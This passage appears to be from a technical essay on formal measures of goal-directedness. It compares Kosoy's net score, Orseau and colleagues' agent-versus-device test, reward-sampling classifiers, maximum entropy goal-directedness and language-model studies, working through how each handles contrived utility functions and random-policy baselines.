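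The post calls the second component of utility complexity the specification complexity. For the constant utility function, this component is nearly as large as the whole behavior complexity, so that function gives almost no compression. The telos margin is the behavior complexity, plus a small constant, minus the utility complexity. It cannot be negative, because the contrived utility function is always available.

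The author expects an AI that maximizes paperclips to have an enormous margin, since it responds to every obstacle in its way but specifying its goal takes little more than a program that recognizes paperclips. A pocket calculator has almost no margin, because its goal would be to give the right answer to each input, which takes as long to state as the calculator's behavior. The author places humans in between.

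The specification complexity also gives a two-part code, but only for optimal agents. An agent that matches the pattern in 900 places is optimal for the goal "match the pattern in at least 900 places", though not for matching the pattern itself. Describing that goal takes about 30 bits, and singling out the list takes 465 more, so the total is again 495 bits. But the level of performance is now part of the agent's goal, so a machine that adopted this goal on the agent's behalf would have no reason to go beyond 900 matches.

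The claim about the paperclip AI also needs qualification. Under any computable prior, the margin is close to zero however resourceful the AI is, which is the same limit Kosoy encountered. Like her unbounded version, the post avoids this limit by using a form of Solomonoff's prior. But a computable agent will not generally be exactly optimal under that prior, so the measure may not assign the paperclip AI the simple goal its designers had in mind. Kosoy's scores handle this case better because they do not require the agent to be optimal.

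### Two ways to play tic-tac-toe

Rohin Shah compared two players that make the same winning moves at tic-tac-toe. One uses minimax, looking ahead through every continuation of the game and picking the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up each position in a table of moves. If the winning conditions change, the minimax player can still win, but the table is useless.

A later proposal explains the difference by description length. A nine-square board has 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements of X, O and blank, including some that never occur in play. A 16-square board has about 43 million. A table needs new entries for the larger board, while the minimax program stays the same length. In the proposal's similar maze example, a reward function that gives 1 at the exit and a small penalty everywhere else needs only a procedure for recognizing exits, which works in a maze of any size. A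 reward function that gives unrelated values to different squares gets longer as the maze grows.

But for the standard game, the two players follow the same policy. The table's entries are not random, and their shortest description is something like "play minimax", so K, B and the net score are equal for both players. The proposal therefore compares agent designs, which produce a policy for each environment. We can get the same effect by including the rules of the game in what the agent observes. The two players then have different policies, and only the minimax player does well on the goal "win under whatever rules apply".

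How much a goal compresses a policy also depends on whether our measure of complexity includes computation. One commenter described a chess program that learns by playing against itself. Checking for checkmate might take 100 bytes of code, the training program 50,000 bytes, and the trained network a billion. Kolmogorov complexity ignores the year of training, so the player's complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes. As with the code for the safe, the goal looks much simpler than the policy only if we include the computation, or count the billion bytes that run during a game.

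### Energy functions

If we ascribe a goal whenever doing so compresses a system's behavior, we might also ascribe goals to systems that seek nothing. One critic of simplicity as a test of agency gives the example of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. Whenever it produces an output, the network probably minimizes a fairly short "energy function" of its weights and internal activity. This function has the form of a utility function, but we could learn almost nothing from it about the wants of the characters the model plays, because it describes numbers inside the network and not anything in the world.

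The critic guesses that such a function would be of roughly the same order of length as the network. If it is about as long, it saves few bits or none, and its net score is close to zero. But the critic also expects there to be approximate energy functions much shorter than the policy. Under the net score, any of these counts as a goal if the network does far better on it than random policies do.

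In reply, the author largely accepted the critic's example. He said that he models people as accumulating money, prestige and similar resources because those are the concepts he has. If some alien mathematics predicted people's movements better, and he could use it in practice, he would switch to it. Dennett similarly allows that creatures with other senses or interests would see patterns that we miss. This is a good answer for someone who only wants predictions, but it does not help a machine that has to act for a person, since the alien description might contain nothing that the person would recognize as worth having.

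A more promising reply is to restrict which utility functions count. Along with the remark about compression, Kosoy suggested using "instrumental" reward functions, which depend on the state of the environment and not on arbitrary features of the agent's own behavior. This would exclude an energy function defined on a network's internal activity. It would also mean that a policy that always takes the same action doesn't count as pursuing that action. One reader raised that case as an objection to treating a short description as sufficient for having a goal.

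The restriction still allows us to ascribe a goal to lightning. In *True Believers*, Dennett recalls an electrician who explained that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best. This goal is short to state, concerns the outside world and helped the electrician protect a water pump, but few people would conclude that lightning wants anything.

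*Measuring Optimization Power* adds a condition that might deal with such cases. Yudkowsky holds that we should take the intentional stance only if no better description avoids talk of optimization. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it *wants* to come up heads adds nothing. Physics would presumably provide the better description of lightning. But Yudkowsky notes that this condition depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine and would not need to ascribe goals to people. This is awkward for a machine meant to serve people's goals, because it would have less reason to think people had goals as it became more capable.

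## Comparing goal-directed models with other models of the same behavior

Yudkowsky's condition is that we should ascribe a goal only if no description without one is better. To apply it, we compare a model that predicts behavior from a goal with one that predicts it in some other way. If the observed behavior has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the goal-directed model and 1 in 1,000,000 under the other, the behavior favors the goal-directed model by 1,000 to 1, or about 10 bits.

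The comparison needs a specific alternative model and a model of how agents make mistakes, since even competent agents make some. It also has to deal with contrived utility functions, because one can be constructed to predict any fixed policy perfectly.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. A device is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent is described by a goal, and we predict its actions by working out what would serve that goal in its environment. The paper's example of a system suited to the agent description is the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo. "It wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a mechanical account, which would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights.

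Each hypothesis is a weighted average of many models. The device hypothesis, M_d, averages over rules, and the agent hypothesis, M_g, averages over utility functions. The weights can be equal if the list is short, or 2^(−length) if it includes every program. If the two hypotheses start with equal probability, Bayes's theorem gives

P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g and M_d now stand for the probability that each hypothesis gives to the observed actions.

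To allow for mistakes, Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from the remaining actions. The observer doesn't know ε, so the method averages over all values from 0 to 1. If there are two options at every step and one is always better, a record with m better choices in T steps has the probability

1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, m)]

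For the agent that matches a simple pattern in 900 of 1,000 places, this probability corresponds to 474 bits. Adding 20 bits for the goal gives 494, almost the same as the 495 bits of the two-part code.

The averaging also includes values of ε above one half, which let the negated goal fit the agent's choices. An agent with an ε of 0.9 takes the worse option nine times out of ten. With errors this frequent, the goal "break the pattern" predicts the choices exactly as well as "match the pattern" does, so its only disadvantage is the 5 extra bits in its description. Capping ε at one half would restore the large gap, but it would again assume that agents do not systematically fail at what they want.

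### Four balloons

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. They moved a triangle along various paths and calculated which hypothesis predicted each path better. The agent hypothesis had only four goals, one for each balloon, with equal weights. The device hypothesis covered rules that react to the cell ahead and the triangle's last move. There are 24 combinations of the two and four possible moves, which gives 4^24, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules.

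The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under each hypothesis, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
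| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Changes its target balloon partway | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The direct path to the magenta balloon favors the agent hypothesis by about 900 to 1. The slow path to the blue balloon still counts as agency, because the balloon is hard to reach and random errors rarely lead there.

For the path with two targets, Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent hypothesis in which an agent can change its goal, with a probability that decreases over time. Without goal changes, the agent hypothesis scores 92.14, and the result shifts to favor the device hypothesis.

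The random path shows a limit of comparing only two hypotheses. A model that chooses among the four moves with equal probability would score 138.6, better than either hypothesis. Because the method divides all the probability between those two, it still assigns 92% to the device.

The wall-following result is also weaker than it looks, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals and so was never compared with the simple turning rule. Orseau and colleagues note that one might be tempted to say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls", and they argue that the rule removes the appearance of agency. The contrived utility function was not among the four goals either, so the experiments don't test how the method handles it.

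### When every program is allowed

Orseau and colleagues also describe a universal version that weights all computable devices and utility functions by 2^(−description length). This version includes the contrived utility function that rationalizes a given device's behavior. Because that function takes only a few more bits to describe than the device, the agent hypothesis can never be much less probable than the device hypothesis.

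The device hypothesis can't do much worse than the agent hypothesis either, because a device can be a short planner plus a goal, which is also why Kosoy penalizes computation. Orseau and colleagues call the planner an "interpreter" for agents. If the planner takes 500 bits, no behavior can favor the agent hypothesis by more than about 500 bits, however long we watch. For the agent with 900 matches, the two hypotheses do almost equally well, because "alternate 0 and 1, with some errors" is equally short as a rule and as a goal.

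They address this by using the speed prior, which penalizes devices for running time, including time spent planning. But the agent hypothesis has no penalty for planning, so almost everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest weighting each utility function by 2^(−2ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its description.

Doubling the penalty raises the contrived function's total the most, because nearly all of that total comes from its description. In the 1,000-choice example, its total rises from 514 bits to 1,018, while the simple pattern's rises from 494 to 514, so the pattern's lead grows from 20 bits to 504. The factor of two is only an example, though, and none of the paper's experiments uses it.

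In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) define a task as an environment paired with a success condition. They prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the only best policy for some task. Because there are usually many such tasks for the same policy, they question whether we can in principle separate agents from non-agents by assuming a well-defined class of each and checking which one fits the behavior.

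Whether a uniquely best policy must be deterministic depends on which policies are allowed. Suppose a driver must take the second exit but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Among policies without memory, the uniquely best one is to turn off at random, with a certain probability at each exit.

The theorem implies that optimality alone cannot distinguish agents from devices, so any distinction has to come from the prior or from a restriction on the goals. A preference for simple tasks is still compatible with the theorem, which does not depend on how many bits a task takes to describe.

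### Sampling reward functions

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid searching for one best goal. They ask how often a policy turns up when we draw reward functions at random and optimize for them. They compare three ways of generating a policy:

- Uniform policy sampling picks an action at random for every state.
- Uniform reward sampling draws a reward between −1 and 1 for every transition between states, then finds a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards.
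- Uniform sparsity sampling does the same but gives real rewards to only some transitions and leaves the rest at about zero.

The goal-directedness of a policy is a ratio, for instance

G(π) = P(π | uniform reward sampling) / P(π | uniform policy sampling)

With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4^10, or about a million, deterministic policies. If one in 1,000 draws of rewards leads to π, then G is about 1,000.

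Under this method, every policy still has a contrived reward function. The reward functions close to it are as likely to come up as those close to any other policy's, so they raise the probability of every policy equally. A policy gets a high G only if many other reward functions also lead to it.

Sparse sampling goes further, and Xu and Rivera introduce it to exclude "convoluted, degenerate reward functions". A contrived function has to reward the right action in each of the ten states, which a draw with only two rewarded transitions can't do. But sparsity is a rough substitute for simplicity. The rule "one point for every step to the right" is very short but not sparse, and a few rewards scattered over a huge world are sparse but may take many bits to specify.

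Calculating G directly is impractical, so Xu and Rivera estimate it with a classifier. They generate equal numbers of policies in two ways, one of which uses sampled rewards, and train the classifier to tell which way produced each policy. If the classifier assigns a policy a probability p of coming from sampled rewards, then G = p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 means a G of 9.

The first experiment used 10,000 randomly generated worlds, each with 10 states and 4 actions, where every state had an action that stays put. The best predictor of a policy's origin was whether it stayed put. Policies optimized for sampled rewards stayed put less often and kept more states within reach. A neural network did no better than a simple logistic classifier, and neither could reliably tell policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones.

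In less structured worlds, even the basic comparison failed. Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions for one such world and found that the most common optimal policy came up only one to three times. Making the rewards sparser did not fix this. If optimal policies are spread almost evenly over all possible policies, G is close to 1 for each of them, so the method can't single any out.

The second experiment used Taxi, a standard test environment in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, and their classifiers learned to separate the two groups. They then changed 70 to 80 actions in some policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the classifiers' ratings barely changed. The ratings also stayed the same when they changed the action in every state but kept the taxi still wherever it had been still before.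 The classifiers had apparently learned how often a policy keeps the taxi still, and Xu and Rivera call the results inconclusive.

Their third experiment used a language model, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. They trained versions of it further on school mathematics problems, using a training signal from every token (a word or piece of a word), from ten random tokens, or from only one. They then trained a classifier on the internal activity of some of these models and applied it to models trained on a different set of problems. It ranked those models in the expected order, rating the one-token models most goal-directed. Its accuracy was above 70% for models trained on every token.

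Sparse training has a detectable effect that carries over from one set of problems to another, but it is much less clear that this effect has anything to do with goals. Nobody had independent evidence that the one-token models pursued goals more than the others, and Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no ground truth to check against.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such traces exist in general. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that goals have no recognizable signature. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera's findings, because Xu and Rivera looked at activity in versions of a single model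 rather than the raw weights of separate networks.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use uniform random choice as the rival model and put more effort into the model of an imperfect agent. For a given utility function U, they consider every level of expected utility that some policy can reach. At each level they take the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the one whose actions are least predictable. It achieves that much of U and is otherwise as random as possible. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better the most accurate of these policies predicts the actual policy π than random choice does:

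MEG_U(π) = max_{π′} E_π[ Σ_t ( log π′(a_t | s_t) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π′ ranges over the highest-entropy policies, a_t is the action at step t, s_t is the information available then, and n is the number of options.

In environments where the agent sees the current state, the probability that these policies choose an action grows exponentially with the action's value multiplied by a rationality parameter β. The policy is random at β = 0 and approaches optimal behavior as β increases. Unlike an agent that errs with a fixed probability ε, an agent following this policy makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

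The paper's example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best model predicts its move with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. Its MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese has an MEG of 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit.

For the agent that matches the pattern in 900 of 1,000 places, MEG is 531 bits, close to the 535 bits over random that we get from a fair-coin baseline. But the two measures treat the negated goal differently. MEG stays the same if we multiply U by any nonzero number, even a negative one, because β can also be negative, so the goal "break the pattern" also scores 531 bits.

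MacDermott and colleagues defend this unsigned scoring by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a policy's performance on U is an accident. They also mention that the score could simply be made negative whenever the policy does worse than random. A machine can't use the unsigned score to learn whether a person wants to eat or to starve, but ignoring the sign may be an advantage for detecting dangerous systems. One online reviewer wanted a measure that, relative to human values, gives a superintelligent machine a high score whether it serves those values or works against them.

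MEG has no penalty for complexity. It deals with the contrived function by considering only utility functions of target variables that the observer chooses, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. If the targets include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as MacDermott and colleagues concede. They note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it outputs would tell us little.

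Leaving out the actions rules out contrived goals only if the other variables don't record the actions. If a utility function may depend on a robot's square at each step, the contrived goal "be on square 12 at step 1, square 13 at step 2, and so on" can reward the exact path the robot takes without mentioning an action. But if the choice of variables is too narrow and omits something the agent cares about, its MEG may be misleadingly low.

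The paper also proves that if an agent's decisions affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, the agent is at least as goal-directed toward those variables as toward the target. An agent working toward some state of the world next week will therefore look at least as directed toward tomorrow's state. An observer doesn't have to wait long for evidence of a goal, but can't tell from the score which goal is the final one.

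### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up than it intended. The agent gains 10 points at the goal, loses 10 on a cliff square, and loses 1 on any other square.

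Each policy received two scores. The known-utility score uses the environment's actual rewards. The unknown-utility score uses a neural network that assigns a utility to each state and is trained to make the score as high as possible.

In the first experiment, the policy took a random action with probability ε, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the known-utility score fell from 2.4 to 0.20 and the unknown-utility score from 26.1 to 2.9. Both were close to zero at 0.9. The known-utility score was low even at ε = 0.1, probably because the model of an imperfect agent gives a low probability to mistakes that lose a lot of utility, such as a random step toward the cliff.

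The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-utility score mostly falls as the task gets easier, because doing well on an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal, though the score rises slightly at four goal squares. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the true rewards do. Without a penalty for detailed utility functions, MEG can therefore be higher for a goal narrower than the one the policy was optimized for.

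With one goal square, the search over utility functions scored lower on average than the true rewards did. A perfect search would have scored at least as high, assuming the network can represent those rewards. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search can stop at a local optimum, so the unknown-utility score is only a lower bound.

### Objections to the measure

The reviewer who liked the unsigned scoring complained, among other things, that a policy is guaranteed the maximum score only if it is the unique best or worst policy for U, and often there isn't one. One of the paper's authors replied that this is how it should be, because following the only best policy is strong evidence of a goal, while following one of many best policies is more likely to be an accident. The constant utility function is the extreme case, since every policy is best for it.

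The reviewer also found an error in the proof that MEG can't be negative. The author agreed that the proof was "nonsense" and replaced it. The corrected proof relies on the uniform policy always being one of the models compared, which means the best model predicts at least as well as uniform choice.

A third complaint was that MEG doesn't test how behavior responds to changes. A stone might happen to be the right size to seal a bottle, but it would not adapt if someone widened the opening. MacDermott and colleagues raise the related concern that MEG covers only the situations a policy encounters, so two nearly identical policies can score very differently if their first actions take them to different parts of the world. They suggest calculating MEG under deliberate changes to the environment but leave this to future work.

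Rajcic and Søgaard raise cases where effort makes no difference. If there is no cheese, or if the mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it moves, random behavior is as good as any other. MEG returns zero in the first case, but Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is also the highest score available there, so every behavior is technically equally directed toward the cheese. This seems harmless, since the behavior gives no evidence either way. For the black hole, they say the result depends on how we set up the model.

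Their objection about detail is more serious. A mouse that reaches the cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and they see no general way to distinguish a goal from the same goal with an added condition. The narrower goal in CliffWorld is an example of this problem. They add that when a second mouse competes for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

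They conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett's view implies much the same. But once an observer has fixed the environment, the rival model and the permitted goals, one goal can still fit far better than another.

### Language models with assigned goals

Two later studies assign language models a goal instead of searching for one. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt, a co-author of the MEG paper, and colleagues, separates a model's willingness to pursue a goal from its ability to do so. A model may fail at a long task because it can't do one of the steps or because it doesn't put in the effort. The study uses subtasks to estimate what each model can do, then compares the model's result on the whole task with the best result those abilities would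 allow. The four main tasks require gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out plans.

Because the experimenters state the goal in advance, the method avoids the contrived utility function, but it can't discover a goal nobody assigned. It also addresses a weakness in MEG, which could give a low score to a model that was strongly directed at a goal but lacked the skill to achieve it.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate grids toward a goal square. They compared its moves with optimal policies while varying the grid size, number of obstacles and arrangement of goals. They also examined its internal activity and found a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. When the model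 reasoned before acting, its internal activity shifted from representing spatial cues toward representing the choice of the next move.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that behavior alone is not enough to show how an agent represents and pursues its objectives. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, an earlier theoretical paper from 2022, took a related approach. It checks whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its having beliefs about hidden states and acting optimally on them, instead of comparing how well different models predict its behavior.

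Evidence from inside a system could help rule out contrived goals. A system that only follows a fixed list of moves doesn't need to represent where the goal is, but one that is heading for the goal probably does. Arghal and colleagues, however, knew which square to look for. An observer who didn't know the goal would first have to work out which of the many things a model represents it is trying to bring about.

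## How the answer depends on which random policies are used

A random policy might flip a fair coin at every choice, follow a short program picked at random, or follow a program that is both short and quick to run. Whether Kosoy's test excludes the contrived goal depends on which of these kinds of policy the baseline ξ contains. Her position first differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's here, because a baseline of coin flips brings back something very like their impossibility result.

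The effect is easiest to see for an agent that makes N choices between 0 and 1 without observing anything, such as the one that matched an alternating pattern in 900 of 1,000 places. Its policy π is a list of N digits, so there are 2^N policies. The calculations below follow from the definitions of B, K and the net score but, except where noted, do not come from Kosoy or her critics. They ignore constant terms of a few bits, such as the length of the instruction that turns a list into the goal of producing that list, unless these terms could change the result.

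### Coin flips

With a fair-coin baseline, every list has a probability of 2^(−N). Only π fully satisfies the contrived goal U_π, so B(π, U_π) is N bits. Describing U_π takes about as many bits as describing π, so

S(π, U_π) ≈ N − K(π)

The contrived goal's net score is therefore the number of bits by which π can be compressed. It is about 0 for a list of coin flips and close to N for a very regular list.

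The two-part code limits how far another goal U can beat this score. It describes π by stating U, the level of performance and π's place among the 2^(N−B) lists that do at least as well. Here the level takes about log₂ N bits, because B lies between 0 and N. No description of π is shorter than K(π), which means that

K(π) ≤ K(U) + log₂ N + N − B(π, U)

Since S(π, U) is B(π, U) − K(U), we can rearrange this as

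S(π, U) ≤ N − K(π) + log₂ N ≈ S(π, U_π) + log₂ N

So no goal can beat the contrived one by more than the bits needed to state the level of performance, plus the fixed costs.

In the 1,000-choice example, the shortest description of the agent's list takes about 495 bits, so the contrived goal scores about 505. Matching the pattern scores 515. The 10-bit difference comes from the bits needed to state the number of matches. If we also count about 10 bits for the instruction "reward this exact list", the contrived goal's score drops to about 495.

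Changing the universal machine can shift the lengths of both descriptions by much more than 10 or 20 bits, so a lead of that size isn't decisive, even though it looks so when read as odds. Watching the agent for longer barely helps. If it makes a million choices and matches the pattern in 90% of them, the pattern has a B of about 531,000 bits, yet the contrived goal is at most about 20 bits behind, plus the fixed costs. Armstrong and Mindermann found that the degenerate planner-reward pairs are within a few bits of the simplest pair. Similarly, with coin flips, the contrived goal is within a few bits of the highest net score. Both results hold because the description contains one copy of the policy and almost nothing else.

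A sensible goal can outscore the contrived goal only by a limited margin, but the contrived goal's lead has no similar limit. Suppose the agent alternates between 0 and 1 but gives the wrong digit at every tenth place. It still has 900 matches, so the pattern still scores 515. But because the mistakes are now regular, a rule of perhaps 35 bits generates the whole list. The contrived goal then scores about 965 and wins by 450 bits, so the method in effect treats the agent's mistakes as intentional.

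This matters for people, whose errors are often systematic. Kosoy's approach had an advantage over planner-reward pairs because it did not need to describe a person's biases. It loses this advantage when the random policies are coin flips, because the contrived goal then gets credit for every regularity in the behavior, including biases.

### The goal of acting like a copy of one's brain

A commenter on PreDCA, Kosoy's proposal for an AI that infers its user's goal, raised essentially this problem. The commenter asked which distribution the random policies come from, and supposed it was the maximum-entropy one, in which all sequences of actions are equally likely. Under that distribution, if a person takes more actions than the number of bits needed to specify their brain, the method would seem to conclude that their utility function assigns 1 to acting exactly as a copy of that brain would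 and 0 to anything else.

We can check this with invented numbers. Suppose the brain takes 1,000,000 bits to specify and the person makes 2,000,000 choices between two options. The brain-copy goal then scores about 1,000,000. An ordinary goal that takes 100,000 bits to state needs a B of 1,100,000 to tie with it. If the ordinary goal favors one option at each choice and all choices count equally, the person has to pick the favored option about 91% of the time to reach that B.

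After 20 million choices, the brain-copy goal scores 19 million, and the ordinary goal matches that score only if the person picks the favored option about 99.5% of the time. Anyone who keeps making mistakes at a steady rate will eventually seem to want only to behave as they do. A machine that accepted this conclusion could not help them, because they already achieve that goal perfectly.

Another commenter thought the assumption about the number of bits was unnecessary. They argued that specifying one more action adds one symbol to the goal's program and divides the chance that a random policy complies by the number of available actions. With more than two available actions, a goal that specified more and more actions would see its weight grow without limit.

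This argument should be based on the number of bits rather than the number of symbols. With eight available actions, naming one takes 3 bits, and the chance of a random match falls by a factor of eight, which is also 3 bits, so the two cancel. The brain-copy goal has an advantage only because one program of fixed length generates all the later actions without any more bits, which is why the first commenter's assumption is needed.

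The second commenter also suggested fixing this by drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior, as *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* recommends. The commenter argued that a much simpler goal would then be almost as hard to match as the contrived one, because the only policies that do better on it are too complex to be drawn often. Whether the argument holds depends on how complex those policies are.

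### A baseline of short programs

Under a simplicity baseline, the contrived goal scores about 0 for every policy, because its B and its description length are both about K(π). The brain-copy goal scores 1,000,000 − 1,000,000 = 0, and the goal of producing the list with regular mistakes scores 35 − 35 = 0.

Ordinary goals lose their scores too, because of the limit that led Kosoy to penalize computation: the best policy π* for a goal U is never much more complex than U and the environment prior ζ together. With a search routine of c bits,

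K(π*) ≤ K(U) + K(ζ) + c

Since π* does at least as well on U as any policy π, the chance that a random policy does as well as π is at least the chance of drawing π*, which is about 2^(−K(π*)). Therefore B(π, U) is at most K(π*), and

S(π, U) = B(π, U) − K(U) ≤ K(ζ) + c

Neither term on the right depends on the agent or the goal. If the environment prior takes 200 bits and the search routine 100, no goal can score above 300, however skilled the agent is and however long we watch. The bottom of the range is also fixed, because the constant utility function is always available and scores about −5.

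The commenter's reasoning fails for the safe with the scrambled code, because the policies that do well are slow but not complex. The goal takes 500 bits to state, and the program that tries codes until one works takes about 520 bits, so a random policy opens the safe with a probability of at least about 2^(−520). The net score of "open the safe" is therefore at most about 20.

### Counting the cost of computation

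Kosoy's resource-bounded complexity C is meant to deal with slow programs by counting time and memory as well as program length. In her formal version, a program writes out a circuit that carries out each step of a machine with a finite number of internal states. C counts the program's length, the time and memory it needs to write the circuit, the size of the circuit (which represents the time each step takes), and the memory of the finished machine. That memory is the larger of the number of bits needed to record the machine's internal state and the depth of the circuit (the length of its longest chain of operations).

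Kosoy sets the weight on program length to 1 and leaves the other weights open, and some of them can be zero. If they are all zero, C is just program length, which gives the simplicity baseline again, with its low ceiling.

The two times enter as logarithms, while the amounts of memory enter directly. Each additional unknown binary digit doubles the time a brute-force search takes, which adds one bit to the logarithm of that time, and also makes a stored answer one bit longer. Guessing can be measured on the same scale, since coin flips produce a particular n-digit target with probability 2^(−n).

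If running time counted in full toward a policy's complexity, searching for 30 unknown binary digits would add about a billion bits, although storing the answer takes only 30. A baseline built that way would contain almost no policies that work anything out.

Now suppose that the baseline gives each policy a weight of 2^(−C) and that we subtract C(U), rather than K(U), from B. For the agent that types an irregular code into the safe, the scores then match Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence. They are about 2,000 − 500 = 1,500 for "open the safe" and about 0 for the contrived goal, "type this exact code".

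The same comparison gives a tie if we use coin flips and K. "Open the safe" again scores 2,000 − 500 = 1,500. The 10,000-bit code in the contrived goal can be described as "the code at position i in the list of codes that open the safe". There are about 2^8,000 working codes, so the position takes 8,000 bits and the safe another 500. The contrived goal therefore scores 10,000 − 8,500 = 1,500, which agrees with the limit on how far it can fall behind. This description doesn't help under C, because finding the code at that position means going through up to 2^10,000 codes, which can add another 10,000 bits.

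The table gives approximate net scores, in bits, for both examples.

| Goal | Fair coin, with K | Simplicity baseline, with K | Resource-bounded baseline, with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the pattern | 515 | 0 | 0 |
| Produce this exact list | 505 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the safe | 1,500 | at most 20 | 1,500 |
| Type this exact code | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |

Only the resource-bounded baseline puts a large gap between an ordinary goal and the contrived one, and only in the case of the safe. The agent with 900 matches gets no credit for matching the pattern, because a short, fast program matches it perfectly. Policies that do nothing score low for the same reason.

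We also can't keep the coin flips and just penalize computation when we describe the goal. That would be enough for the safe, where the contrived goal would score 10,000 − 10,000 = 0. But a list of 1,000 zeros has a short description and is quick to produce, so the goal of producing exactly that list would still score over 980.

### How high a score can go

Counting computation raises the ceiling on net scores without removing it. If an exhaustive search for the best policy takes T steps, the searching policy costs about log₂ T bits more than the descriptions of the goal, the environment prior and the search routine. With the price of time at 1, and leaving memory aside, this gives

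S(π, U) ≤ C(ζ) + c + log₂ T

A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second for a year would complete about 3 × 10^25 steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 85. So a goal that such a machine could optimize by brute force can score at most about 85 bits plus a constant. High scores are possible only for goals whose best policies no feasible search could find. The safe is one such goal, and human goals such as running a business or raising a child presumably qualify too, since the number of possible plans is enormous, though a good shortcut for finding the best plan would lower the score.

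The scores also depend on the weight given to search time. If that weight is α instead of 1, the searching policy scores about 520 + 2,000α bits, while the lowest-scoring stored code still scores about 2,000.

| Price of search time (α) | Cheapest policy that opens the safe | Score for "open the safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 1,020 | 520 |
| 0.5 | 1,520 | 1,020 |
| 0.75 or more | 2,000 | 1,500 |

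The contrived goal stays at about 0 however time and memory are weighted, because any change in the complexity of the policy changes the complexity of U_π by the same amount. But the weighting could reverse the order of two ordinary goals if one is hard because it takes a long search and the other because it takes a lot of memory.

Kosoy suggests using this dependence to measure intelligence in another way. If only one resource has a price, the measure is the lowest price at which a policy is perfectly goal-directed, meaning that no finite machine can match it. PreDCA, however, needs the baseline to be settled in advance. To screen out far more capable agents, it checks whether a candidate user's B is in the range expected of a human. That range would grow with the number of choices the person had made if the baseline were coin flips, and would depend on the prices if it were resource-bounded.

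Penalizing running time also has a practical advantage. A commenter asked how any physical computer could run PreDCA when K can't be computed. The reply was that the AI would make increasingly well-informed guesses, much as one can estimate how likely a mathematical statement is to be true before it is proved. C can be calculated exactly in principle. If we already know a way to produce something with a total of 300 bits, and time has a weight of 1, any program with a lower total has fewer than 300 bits and finishes within 2^300 steps. That leaves finitely many programs to try, each for a limited number of steps. This calculation is also infeasible in practice, but approximations would have a definite target.

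We can't determine which baseline to use by observing a person, because every baseline is applied to the same policy. The choice is therefore a normative assumption by Armstrong and Mindermann's definition. It is unusually impersonal, because neither the baseline nor the simplicity prior refers to food, friendship or anything else a person might want. But it still affects the conclusions. An observer who used coin flips would conclude that people want their own biases, while one who used a resource-bounded baseline might not.

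### How ADAM avoids the low ceiling

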